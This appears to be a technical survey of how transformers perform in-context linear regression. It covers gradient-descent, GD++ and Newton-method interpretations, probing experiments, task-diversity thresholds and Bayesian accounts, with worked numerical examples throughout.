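A second head can supply the missing subtraction. For small scores s_i, exp(s_i) is approximately 1 + s_i, so a softmax average is roughly the plain mean of the outputs plus a small part that depends on the scores. If a second head uses the opposite scores and the layer subtracts its result, the mean cancels and the useful, score-dependent part doubles. Von Oswald and colleagues found this pattern in trained weights. A single softmax head could not match the loss of a gradient step. Two heads came much closer but did not quite match it, and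 the unwanted entries in their key-query matrices almost cancelled. Layer normalisation made the match with gradient descent worse.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, worked out what such layers learn in more detail. They trained softmax layers with different numbers of heads on prompts with 40 examples in five dimensions. In every head, the key-query matrix became a multiple ω of the identity and the value weights passed on only the output, multiplied by some number μ. The whole layer therefore comes down to two numbers per head:

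ŷ = Σ_h μ_h Σ_i y_i exp(ω_h x_i·x_q) / Σ_j exp(ω_h x_j·x_q)

With one head, ω was about 0.52 and μ about 1.42. This layer performs kernel regression, averaging the example outputs with more weight on examples that resemble the query. With two heads, ω was about 0.13 and −0.13, and μ about 3.5 and −3.5. The small ω keeps the scores in the range where the exponential is nearly linear, and the large μ compensates for the small difference between the heads' outputs. Layers with more heads learned nearly the same predictor. Some of their heads shared a role, and in a four-head model one head shrank to almost nothing.

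To first order in ω, the prediction with two or more heads is

ŷ ≈ (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i − x̄)·x_q, with η = 2|ω||μ|

where ω and μ are the values for the two-head layer and x̄ is the mean of the example inputs. He and colleagues call this debiased gradient descent. The mean drops out because adding the same vector to all the inputs adds the same amount to all the scores, which leaves softmax weights unchanged. On a long prompt with centred inputs, x̄ is close to zero and the difference from an ordinary step is negligible. On a short one it can be large. In the two-example prompt x̄ is (1, 0.5), and with η = 1 the prediction is −0.25, where the ordinary step gives 0.5.

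The measured step size was 0.89, close to the theoretical optimum of 0.88, which is given by 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/n) for task weights of variance 1/d and noise variance σ² = 0.1. The exponential function is apparently not essential, since normalised attention with other functions that are nearly linear around zero, such as 1 + tanh(x), learned the same pattern, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01. When the inputs were correlated, the key-query matrices were no longer multiples of the identity, and the layer learned a preconditioned step, the softmax counterpart of Γ⁻¹.

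The supporting theorem is weaker than those for linear attention. He et al. prove that a softmax layer comes arbitrarily close to debiased gradient descent as ω shrinks and μ grows in proportion. They also prove that this limit is optimal, but only among layers whose heads all have ω of the same size, and only for an approximation of the true loss. They call the result nearly Bayes-optimal "up to a proportional factor", but that factor depends heavily on noise. In the limit of many dimensions and examples, with eight examples per dimension, their bound allows up to 2.1 times the minimum error when the noise variance is 0.1, and up to 12 times when it is 0.01.

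### When softmax behaves like linear attention

Softmax attention can also become linear without small scores or a second head, if the prompt is long enough. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) builds on a property of Gaussian distributions. If the tokens z come from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C, then with infinitely many tokens, softmax attention averages the values Vz with weights proportional to exp(a·z), where a depends linearly on the query token. The token density is proportional to exp(−½ zᵀC⁻¹z), and multiplying it by exp(a·z) and normalizing gives a Gaussian with covariance C and mean Ca. The output is therefore VCa, which is linear in the query. Linear attention, divided by the number of tokens, converges to the same expression.

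In regression, a token (x_i, y_i) is Gaussian once w is fixed, so the result applies. Boursier and Boyer bound how much the layer's output and gradients on a finite prompt differ from their infinite-prompt limits. They use these bounds to carry over the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues to softmax attention. With the same kind of initial weights and long enough prompts, gradient flow brings a softmax layer's error as close as desired to the lowest possible error in the infinite-prompt limit. The proof covers correlated inputs but does not give the prompt length required.

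In Boursier and Boyer's experiments, in five dimensions with noisy outputs, linear attention had a lower error than softmax at each prompt length, and the gap narrowed as the prompts grew. He et al. found the opposite ranking because they trained with 40 examples and tested with up to 100. Beyond 40 examples, the softmax models kept improving, while the error of linear attention began to rise because its weights contained the factor 1/40, which made its step too large. Boursier and Boyer trained and tested at the same length, and their linear attention divides by the number of tokens. Softmax adjusts to the prompt length by itself, but at lengths used in training it gives a noisier version of the same step.

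## Which iterative method deeper transformers carry out

One layer of linear attention can do no better than a single gradient step, so a transformer that matches OLS must get the rest of its accuracy from its other layers. The simplest guess is that each additional layer takes another gradient step, but this would converge slowly on the prompt (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 1. With η = 1, the prediction for the query (0, 1) is 0.5 after one step, 0 after two and −0.125 after three, and it takes 24 steps to come within 0.01 of the correct answer, −1. The 12-layer transformer that Garg and colleagues trained nearly matches OLS on much larger problems, so researchers have looked for faster methods that a few layers could carry out.

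### Why plain gradient descent is slow

As before, let S = (1/n) XᵀX be the covariance of the prompt's inputs, and let w* be the OLS weights. A gradient step multiplies the remaining error, w − w*, by I − ηS. Along an eigenvector of S (a direction that S only stretches, by a factor s called the eigenvalue), the step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηs.

In the two-example prompt the eigenvalues are 1.31 and 0.19. With η = 1, the factors are −0.31 and 0.81. The error in the first direction is almost gone after three steps, while the error in the second loses only a fifth of its size each time. After k steps the prediction is

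−1 + 1.618 · 0.809^k − 0.618 · (−0.309)^k

A larger step would reduce the error faster in the slow direction, but above η = 1.53 the error in the other direction grows. The best compromise, η = 4/3, only improves the factor from 0.81 to 0.75. In general, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 6.9 here.

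One remedy is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix A, so that each step multiplies the error by I − ηAS. If A were S⁻¹, one step with η = 1 would reduce the error to zero. But computing S⁻¹ is most of the computation in solving the regression, so in practice A is an approximation, such as the fixed matrix a single layer learns in pretraining.

Newton's method for matrix inversion instead works out the inverse from the prompt itself. It starts from a rough guess M_0 and repeats

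M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k

The matrix I − M_k S measures how far M_k is from the inverse of S. Substituting the update gives I − M_{k+1} S = (I − M_k S)², so every iteration squares the error. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. The weights at iteration k are M_k (1/n) Xᵀy.

If M_0 is the identity, these weights after k iterations equal those after 2^k gradient steps with η = 1.

| Iterations after the first estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
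|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.125 | −0.313 |
| 3 | −0.313 | −0.703 |
| 4 | −0.438 | −0.946 |
| 5 | −0.547 | −0.998 |

Gradient descent also reaches every estimate in the last column, but later. A single prediction could therefore come from either method, so distinguishing them requires measuring how quickly the estimate improves from layer to layer.

### Changing the inputs as well as the targets

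In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues also trained models with several layers of linear attention, and these generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour fitted a variant that the paper names GD++. Each layer takes its gradient step and, at the same time, changes every input, including the query:

x_j ← x_j − γ XᵀX x_j

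One attention head can process both the errors and the inputs. Its scores are already the dot products x_i·x_j, so if the value matrix passes on the inputs as well as the errors, the head also computes Σ_i (x_i·x_j) x_i, which equals XᵀX x_j.

The change turns an eigenvalue λ of XᵀX into λ(1 − γλ)². With a suitable γ, this shrinks the large eigenvalues a lot and the small ones hardly at all, so the problem is better conditioned for the next gradient step.

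The two-example prompt shows how much this can help. There XᵀX has the eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38, and γ = 0.25 makes both equal to 0.3125. The inputs become (0.5, −0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), which are perpendicular and equally long, and the query becomes (−0.25, 0.75). The first layer's gradient step has meanwhile left a prediction of 0.5 and errors of 0.5 and −1 on the examples. In the second layer, the query's dot products with the new inputs are −0.3125 and 0.3125. If that layer weights the sum by 3.2, it adds

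3.2 · (0.5 · (−0.3125) + (−1) · 0.3125) = −1.5

and the prediction is −1. Two layers of GD++ thus solve a problem on which two plain steps predict 0. Of course, γ = 0.25 is the ideal value for this particular prompt, whereas a trained network has to use the same γ for all of them.

Von Oswald and colleagues first tested a looped model, which applies one layer twice. Its predictions resembled those of plain gradient descent early in training, but by the end they matched those of GD++, for which the researchers had tuned η and γ. As with the single layer, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. The γ in the trained weights fell from 0.179 for prompts with ten examples to 0.029 for prompts with a hundred, as one would expect, because the eigenvalues of XᵀX grow with the number of examples. With 25 examples, the learned γ of 0.099 brought the condition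 numbers of most prompts close to 1, but they would have risen steeply as γ increased past 0.1.

A model with five different layers also matched GD++ almost perfectly once each step of GD++ had its own η and γ. Its loss was close to zero and lower than that of a looped model that applied one layer ten times, so the separate settings matter. However, averaging the weights now raised the loss for most random seeds. The paper attributes this to changes of scale in one layer that another layer can undo, which its simple correction does not account for. That may well be right, but the evidence that the five-layer model carries out GD++ is then mostly that its predictions match those of a method with ten adjustable numbers.

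### A preconditioner stored in the weights

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, began with a more restricted model. They fixed some of the weights of each linear attention layer so that it could change the outputs but not the inputs, which rules out GD++. Such a model with L layers takes exactly L steps of the form

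w_{l+1} = w_l − A_l ∇L(w_l)

where ∇L is the gradient of the squared error on the prompt examples and training sets the matrices A_l.

They trained three layers on prompts with 20 examples in five dimensions. The inputs had variance 1 in three directions, 1/4 in the fourth and 1/16 in the fifth, and the task weights varied more in directions where the inputs varied less. All three matrices converged to multiples of Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the input covariance, and the loss fell almost to zero. If the layers carried out plain gradient descent, the matrices would be multiples of the identity, but they came no closer to that form during training.

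When Ahn and colleagues let the layers change the inputs as well, the trained transformer combined both techniques. The gradient steps still used Σ⁻¹, and each layer before the last also transformed the inputs as in GD++. The step sizes now grew from the first layer to the last, because later layers work on better-conditioned inputs and can take larger steps. For the same reason, the weight on the sum in the worked example above goes from 0.5 in the first layer to 3.2 in the second. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, Σ⁻¹ is the identity and the combination is GD++.

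The theory behind these experiments becomes weaker with depth. For one layer, Ahn and colleagues prove that a preconditioned gradient step has the lowest possible loss. For two layers, they prove that the best solution uses a separate step size for each coordinate, but only when inputs have equal variance in all directions and the models are restricted to those with symmetric matrices A_l. For any greater depth, they prove that weights of the form they found include points where the gradient of the loss is arbitrarily close to zero. Such points need not be minima, and the loss can have several of them.

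In these experiments, Σ stayed the same throughout a training run. If the directions of large variance changed from prompt to prompt, these models would have the same limitation as the single layer, which can learn only a single matrix as a compromise across prompts.

### Matching layers to iterations

Fu and colleagues tested this case in the standard 12-layer softmax transformer, starting with ordinary Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions. After training, they froze the network and fitted a new linear readout to each layer's activations, which gave a prediction per layer. For each layer, they then found the number of Newton iterations whose errors were most similar to the layer's, and did the same for gradient steps.

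The predictions improved with depth. Between the third and ninth layers, the best-matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The best-matching number of gradient steps rose exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. By the last few layers, the transformer and Newton's method had both nearly reached the OLS solution, so there was little left to improve.

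In the harder test, Fu and colleagues drew new input directions for each prompt, with variance 100 in half of them and variance 1 in the other half. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched the accuracy of 21 Newton iterations, about as many as on the ordinary inputs. Because the directions changed with each prompt, a fixed preconditioner would not have helped, so the network must be computing some correction from the inputs in the prompt.

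GD++ also computes its correction from the prompt, and its effect compounds with depth. After k plain gradient steps, the weights contain powers of S no higher than about k. After k Newton iterations, the highest power is about 2^k or more, depending on the starting point. A GD++ layer turns each eigenvalue into a cubic polynomial of itself, so k layers can reach powers as high as 3^k. Both Newton's method and GD++ should therefore improve rapidly with depth. Fu and colleagues themselves cite later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, which found that a variant of gradient descent can approximate the inverse implicitly and converge as fast as Newton's method.

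Researchers disagree over whether transformers learn "by gradient descent" or by a "second-order method", which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The disagreement is partly about names, because GD++ builds on gradient descent and also uses curvature. Fu and colleagues' evidence is strong against plain gradient descent in this network. It also counts against conjugate gradients and a memory-saving version of BFGS, both of which converged more slowly than the transformer.

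The similar match with BFGS is one reason to doubt that the network literally runs Newton's method, and its number of layers is another. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers, using three to set up the first guess and five to read out the answer. A 12-layer network could therefore perform four iterations this way, far fewer than the 21 that the trained network appears to match. The construction also replaces softmax with a simpler function and lets tokens attend to later ones. The trained network has evidently found something that needs fewer layers, or something that only progresses at a similar rate to Newton's method.

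The construction does fit the trained networks in how little each token has to store. Each token holds only the product M_k x_j for its own input, not the whole matrix M_k, so the hidden size needs to grow only in proportion to the dimension d. In experiments with 20-dimensional inputs, single-headed transformers could mimic OLS with a hidden size of 32 or 64, but not with smaller sizes. A 20 × 20 matrix has 400 entries, too many to store individually in one of these tokens.

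Matching a number of iterations is weak evidence on its own. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads the prompt one token at a time and keeps only a limited memory. Its error was about the same as that of Newton's method stopped after five iterations, but it fitted recent examples better than early ones, as gradient descent does when it updates on one example at a time, whereas the unfinished Newton's method treated all examples alike. The readouts also call for caution, because a readout fitted to layer 5 shows how good a prediction one could make from that layer's activations, but layer 6 need not start from that prediction.

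### Computing the answer without iterating

A network could also calculate the regression solution directly. The difficulty is the matrix inverse, since attention multiplies and adds but does not obviously divide. Akyürek and colleagues get around this with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a known inverse when one example arrives. If B is the current inverse and x the new input, the new inverse is

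B − (Bx)(Bx)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀBx)

Layer normalisation can perform the only division required, which is by a single number. For ridge regression with λ = 1 on the two-example prompt, B starts as the identity. Updating B with the input (1, 0) halves its top-left entry. Updating it with (1, 1) then gives the matrix with rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). Multiplying this matrix by Xᵀy = (3, 1) produces the ridge weights (1, 0).

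The number of layers grows in proportion to the number of examples, as it does with their gradient step. Their trained model had 16 layers for up to 40 examples, so it can't have processed them this way.

*Transformers as Statisticians* gives a construction with an explicit error bound for ridge regression. It uses plain gradient steps, at most three heads per layer and

L = 2κ ln(r) + 1

layers, rounded up, where κ is the condition number after adding the penalty and r is the factor by which the error has to fall. The paper describes this as a mild requirement, since r enters only through its logarithm. For 40 Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions with almost no penalty, though, κ is about 32, and a hundredfold reduction would take about 300 layers. The same gradient-based approach extends to other methods, including Lasso and logistic regression.

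That paper's more original contribution is algorithm selection, in which a transformer is constructed to choose between methods based on the prompt. The transformer can fit ridge regression with several penalties on some of the examples and keep the penalty that best predicts the rest. Or it can first compute a simple statistic of the prompt, for instance to decide between regression and classification.

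In one experiment, a single transformer was trained on prompts with two noise levels, σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. The best ridge penalties for these levels differ by a factor of 25. With 20 examples, the transformer came close to the lowest possible error at both noise levels, which ridge regression with any one penalty could not do. Transformers trained on only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other.

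This shows that the model adapts to the noise, but not that it selects an algorithm. When the noise level is unknown, the Bayes-optimal prediction is an average of the two ridge predictions, weighted by how probable each noise level is given the examples. A model that computed this average would score at least as well as one that selected between them.

### What training finds in a very small network

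With a single input variable and an intercept, the least-squares prediction has a simple closed form:

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(x_q − x̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the means of the example inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance of inputs and outputs. The two-example prompt is a problem of this kind because both of its example inputs begin with 1. Solving it means finding the line through the points (0, 2) and (1, 1). The correct output for the query (0, 1) is the line's slope, which is C/V = −0.25/0.25 = −1.

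*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* builds a transformer that evaluates this formula with two layers, two heads and four numbers per token. The first layer subtracts the means. The second writes V and −V into two of the four entries, and C(x_j − x̄) and its negative, both multiplied by a very small constant, into the other two. Layer normalisation, which is usually used to stabilise training, then divides all four entries by their standard deviation. This is very nearly V/√2 because V is much larger than the scaled terms, so the division turns C(x_j − x̄) into a multiple of (C/V)(x_j − x̄).

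This first version needs long prompts because the means include the query and its placeholder output of zero. The follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, excludes the query from the sums, so it does not need long prompts.

Both papers then trained networks of the same size, ten times each, on prompts with 50 examples. A penalty on the absolute size of some weights pushed unnecessary ones towards zero, to make the result easier to interpret. If a network divides by V as intended, 1/V should rise and fall with the factor applied by its second layer normalisation.

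| | First version | Version that hides the query |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a correlation above 0.9 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lowest correlation | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Correlation in the most accurate run | 0.51 | 0.97 |

Training can therefore find the formula, but it usually finds a different solution, which is not clearly worse. Among the networks with the query hidden, four with correlations below 0.9 were more accurate than one with a correlation of 0.99. The conditions also favoured the closed form, because the training target was the least-squares prediction instead of the true output, and two layers allow little gradient descent. In the first paper's construction, two steps would need three layers.

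Researchers have to check a finding about the internals of one trained network in other trained networks before treating it as a fact about the architecture.

### Reading intermediate results from the activations

Larger networks are too complicated to compare with a construction weight by weight. Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked for intermediate results in the activations of a transformer trained on four-dimensional regression. They froze the transformer and trained a small network, called a probe, to recover either Xᵀy, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need, or the OLS weight vector from the activations of one layer. They trained a separate probe for each prompt length.

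The probes recovered Xᵀy and the weight vector accurately from deep layers but not from the input layer. Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12, the order in which the textbook methods would compute them. The probes could use any of the tokens, and they relied mainly on the token of the latest output. With more than four examples, they relied evenly on the outputs after the fourth. A probe with a hidden layer did better than a linear one, so the network encodes both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the hand-built constructions.

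A probe with a hidden layer might compute Xᵀy itself from raw data that the activations still contain. To check, Akyürek and colleagues trained a control transformer on prompts whose weight vector was always (1, 1, 1, 1), so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes recovered Xᵀy much less accurately from this control, so they rely on something that only the regression model computes.

The probes give good evidence that the model contains Xᵀy and the weight vector, but little evidence about which algorithm produced them. Finding Xᵀy does little to separate the candidates, since nearly all of them use it. Finding the weight vector is slightly more informative. The layer-by-layer gradient descent of the last section stores its progress in the targets and never writes the weights into a token, so a readable weight vector is some evidence against that exact construction. But any accurate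 model must contain enough information to predict w·x_q, and a flexible probe may be able to compute w from that information.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the quantity the probe decodes, which could be a by-product that later layers ignore. Testing this requires an intervention. Suppose one prompt has the weights (2, −1) and another has (1, 3), so the correct answers for the query (0, 1) are −1 and 3. One could run the network on the first prompt, replace its encoding of the weights with the encoding from the second, and let the remaining layers finish. If the prediction changes to 3, the later layers use that encoding. If it stays at −1, they either don't use it or have another copy of the weights. The test is awkward because the encoding is nonlinear, so there is no single direction in the activations to change, and replacing the whole activation would also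 carry over whatever else it contains.

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* took a small network from one of the two runs that passed the correlation check and set every output weight except the largest to zero. The predictions still lay close to the least-squares line. In one of the follow-up's own networks, the largest output weight alone gave the correct slope, while others supplied part of the constant. These tests show where the answer is at the end of the computation, but they do not test whether the network divided by V to get it.

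### Transformers as mesa-optimizers

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimizers. The term comes from a 2019 AI safety paper by Hubinger and colleagues and refers to a learned model that is itself an optimizer. In this description, pretraining is the outer optimization, which adjusts the transformer's weights, while the inner optimization adjusts a small linear model to fit the prompt during the forward pass.

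The inner objective here is the squared error on the prompt examples, which the gradient steps reduce. Pretraining instead minimises the squared error on the query, averaged over many prompts. Without noise and with enough examples, the w that minimises the inner objective also predicts the query perfectly. With noise, ridge regression predicts better than OLS, which minimises the inner objective, so a well-trained model would have to stop the inner optimisation early or add a penalty to it. Von Oswald and colleagues left noisy data and regularisation to further work.

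The inner objective covers only the examples in one prompt, and the process restarts with each new prompt. The network never computes the loss as a number. In the constructions, the attention weights encode the rule for reducing the loss, so the same weights could not minimise a different loss if a prompt required one. Whether this makes the network an optimizer depends on how explicitly one thinks an optimizer must represent its goal.

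Whether the description fits also depends on the method. A network that runs GD++ fits it well because it improves a candidate solution layer by layer. A network that divides C by V reaches the same least-squares answer without trying any candidates, so it does essentially no inner search. Von Oswald and colleagues expect gradient-based learning to be perhaps only one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning, so the description may fit only some transformers.

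## How many different training tasks the model needs

Most of the transformers described so far were trained with a new weight vector in every prompt. If pretraining instead reuses a fixed set of M vectors, two procedures can predict well in training. A model can store the M vectors and use the prompt to identify which one produced it, or it can estimate the weights from the prompt alone, which works for any linear function. Storing the vectors gives the lower training loss, but in the experiments so far, whether enough training leads to that solution depends on M.

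### Weighing known tasks or fitting any linear function

Call the training tasks w_1, ..., w_M. For each one, add up its squared errors on the prompt examples, E_i = Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)². The best possible predictor for prompts built from these tasks is

ŷ = Σ_i p_i (w_i·x_q), with p_i = exp(−E_i/2σ²) / Σ_k exp(−E_k/2σ²)

where σ² is the noise variance. This is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It averages the answers of the known tasks, giving more weight to tasks that fit the prompt better. In Bayesian terms, its prior gives each of the M tasks the same probability and every other task none. Ridge regression, the best predictor when the tasks come from a standard Gaussian, makes no use of the list and predicts ŷ = x_qᵀ(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

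Suppose pretraining contained only the tasks (2, −1) and (1, 0), with a noise variance of 0.25. The table compares the two predictors for the query (0, 1), on a prompt from one of these tasks and on a prompt from a new task.

| Rule behind the prompt | Examples | True answer | dMMSE | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), known | (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 1 | −1 | −0.88 | −0.41 |
| (0, 3), new | (1, 0) → 0, (1, 1) → 3 | 3 | 0.00 | 2.07 |

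On the known task, (2, −1) fits perfectly and (1, 0) has a squared error of 1, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. On the new task neither fits, but (1, 0) has the smaller error and gets almost all the weight. For this query dMMSE can only give answers between −1 and 0, however long the prompt is, whereas ridge regression approaches 3 as the number of examples grows.

Knowing the list of training tasks helps less as the list grows. In eight dimensions with this noise, one example provides at most about 2.5 bits of information about the task. Identifying one of 64 tasks takes 6 bits, which requires at least three examples, while ridge regression needs eight to cover all directions. Identifying one of 32,768 tasks takes 15 bits, which requires at least six examples, nearly as many as ridge regression needs.

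### The reversal between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two predictors a transformer comes to resemble. They drew M weight vectors once from a standard Gaussian in eight dimensions and built every training prompt from one of them, with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. Each prompt had up to 16 pairs. They trained the main network, which had eight layers, a hidden size of 128 and two attention heads, on 128 million prompts.

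With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error matched that of dMMSE, which was as low as possible on the training tasks but far higher than that of ridge regression on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased further, the transformer's error on new tasks approached that of ridge regression much faster than dMMSE's error did.

Raventós and colleagues then kept M fixed and increased the number of prompts per task by doubling and quadrupling the batch size. Up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the model's predictions away from those of ridge regression. From 2^15 tasks on, it moved them closer to ridge regression on both training tasks and new tasks, even though dMMSE is optimal for the training tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead of increasing the batch size reversed the effect at the same point. Raventós and colleagues call this point the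 task diversity threshold, and predict that the change from dMMSE to ridge regression becomes perfectly sharp there as the data per task grow without limit.

They also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks, rescaled to a typical length. With 2^5 training tasks, the transformer did as badly on these as dMMSE. With 2^10 it did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge regression, and with 2^15 it matched ridge regression.

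### In what sense the model is non-Bayesian

In one influential theory, in-context learning is Bayesian inference with the pretraining distribution as the prior. If so, a transformer trained on a fixed set of M tasks should match dMMSE. Above the threshold, its training loss is higher than dMMSE's, and its success on new tasks depends on this departure from the optimum. Raventós and colleagues therefore call the behaviour non-Bayesian. The label can mislead, because ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a Gaussian prior that covers tasks outside the training set. When the researchers drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, the transformer approached the optimal predictor for Laplace tasks, so it had learned the distribution behind its finite set of training tasks.

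A simpler explanation would be that the network stores the tasks imprecisely, so its prior is a blurred version of the list. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each task in dMMSE with a small Gaussian cloud and choosing the cloud width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified dMMSE.

### What moves the threshold

Weight decay, which penalises large network weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. A smaller network, with four layers and a hidden size of 64, had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. Making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, so a network with more capacity needs more distinct training tasks before it stops relying on the ones it knows.

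The thresholds don't seem to come from a storage limit, although the difference between the two networks would fit one. By the usual estimate for this architecture, the main network has about 1.6 million weights and the small one about 0.2 million, and their thresholds differ by the same factor of eight. But widening the main network did not raise its threshold. Increasing the dimension from 8 to 16 to 32, with the signal-to-noise ratio held constant, raised the threshold from roughly 2^14 to 2^15 to 2^16. If storage were the limit, the threshold would have fallen, because each task has more numbers to store at a higher dimension.

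The rise is still modest compared with what dMMSE would need. To do well on new tasks, dMMSE needs a stored task close to every possible task, and the number of stored tasks required grows exponentially with the dimension. With 2^20 training tasks, the transformers stayed close to ridge regression in all three dimensions, while dMMSE fell further behind as the dimension grew.

Garg and colleagues trained models on noise-free, 20-dimensional linear functions. Training on 1,000 distinct weight vectors was enough for some learning of new functions, and 10,000 worked nearly as well as an unlimited supply. When the researchers limited the number of distinct prompts instead, the models needed 100,000 for some learning and a million for nearly full accuracy.

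Ten thousand tasks is below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found even in eight dimensions, but the results don't conflict. A model below the threshold can be accurate on new tasks, though further training on the same tasks hurts its performance on new ones. Garg and colleagues trained on 32 million prompts, a quarter as many as in the main experiment above, and their 10,000-task model might have become worse on new tasks with longer training.

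### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch by weighing how well each predictor fits the training data against how complicated it is. In their account, the transformer's output is a mixture of the two predictors:

ŷ = p · ŷ_dMMSE + (1 − p) · ŷ_ridge, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_dMMSE^β − K_ridge^β)

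Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is ridge regression's loss on the training tasks minus dMMSE's. K is the complexity of each predictor, estimated by compressing its program code and any data it needs. The complexity of dMMSE grows with M because it must include the list of tasks, while ridge regression's stays the same. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained transformers.

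The formula applies Bayes' rule to the two predictors. The complexity term is a prior that favours simple predictors, and the loss term is the evidence from training. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that loss falls as a power of the amount of training, so the evidence grows as N^(1−α) instead of in proportion to N, as it normally would. When the two terms are equal, η is zero and the predictors get equal weight. On the known-task prompt in the table, the model would then predict −0.65.

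Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the model resembles ridge regression. Later the evidence for dMMSE can outweigh it, and the model loses its ability to handle new tasks. Setting η to zero gives the time at which this happens:

N* = [ln 2 · (K_dMMSE^β − K_ridge^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make dMMSE more complex and shrink its advantage ΔL, and both changes delay the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed, in a simpler problem where the model predicts draws from an urn, that N* grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If ΔL becomes very small, the switch may never happen in practice.

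They tested the formula on 72 sets of 11 training runs, covering regression, classification and the urn problem, with three fitted constants per set. For linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average, including at task counts and training times they had not used for fitting. A high figure is easier to reach with many tasks, because both predictors then give similar answers on training tasks and any mixture of them would do well. A better test is how closely p tracks the position of the transformer's predictions between the two, and that correlation was 0.99.

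The account also fits the effect of model size. The fitted β was smaller in wider networks, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity and more memorisation. But the account measures complexity by file compression, which may not reflect what is hard for a transformer to represent. In three of the classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit. Some transformers trained with a constant learning rate also stopped moving towards dMMSE well before the formula predicts. The fits cover only prompts from training tasks.

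Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a bias towards simple solutions and a slow accumulation of evidence. Their account restores a Bayesian reading by putting a prior on predictors as well as on tasks. The original finding still holds, since the model doesn't make the best predictions for its training tasks. How much the account explains depends on the simplicity prior, whose strength they fit to the transformers' behaviour instead of deriving it.

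### Whether the threshold survives longer training

If the account is right, the threshold might only mark the number of tasks above which memorisation takes longer than anyone has trained. Raventós and colleagues tested this possibility in their small network. With few tasks, the network's distance from ridge regression first fell and then rose, and the training step at which it began to rise grew as about M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. Above 2^10 tasks, the distance fell until the end of training, past the step at which this trend predicts a rise. Training four times as long, for two million steps, did not change the threshold. They take this as evidence that the models above the threshold were not simply undertrained.

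Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this using a relative measure, the distance to ridge regression minus the distance to dMMSE, divided by the distance between the two. Suppose the two predictors are 1 apart, and further training brings the model from 0.3 to 0.25 away from ridge regression and from 0.9 to 0.8 away from dMMSE. The model is now closer to both, but its distance to dMMSE fell by more, so the relative measure has moved towards dMMSE. They found this pattern with 256 and 512 tasks in eight dimensions. They expect the distance to ridge regression to start rising eventually, though it had not done so within their 100,000 steps. Their measurements are therefore compatible with those of Raventós and colleagues, and the two groups disagree only about what would happen with further training.

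Evidence from another kind of task favours a real limit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained models on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, and measured memorisation separately for each chain. Above about 256 chains, the models memorised only some of them, and a straight-line extrapolation predicts that they would memorise none at about 5,000. A second estimate, based on how steeply memorisation time rises, was similar. However, both estimates are extrapolations, and they concern Markov chains rather than regression.

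*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that a model can generalise by underfitting dMMSE. If dMMSE is written as a series, the model learns the simple terms early and the complicated ones late, and the simple terms alone come close to the generalising solution. To first order in 1/σ², the dMMSE weights for a task set that is symmetric around zero and has covariance C are C Xᵀy/σ², while the ridge regression weights are Xᵀy/σ². The two agree if C is the identity, which is nearly true once M is much larger than d. The individual tasks matter only in the later terms. On this view, training always moves towards dMMSE, and explaining why models generalise first requires no separate bias towards ridge regression.

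### Exact theory for one layer of linear attention

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) calculate exactly how the number of tasks affects a single layer of linear attention. They let the dimension d grow, with the number of tasks and the prompt length growing in proportion to d and the number of training prompts in proportion to d². The number of prompts has to grow this fast because the layer has about d² trainable weights. Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations agree closely with the results.

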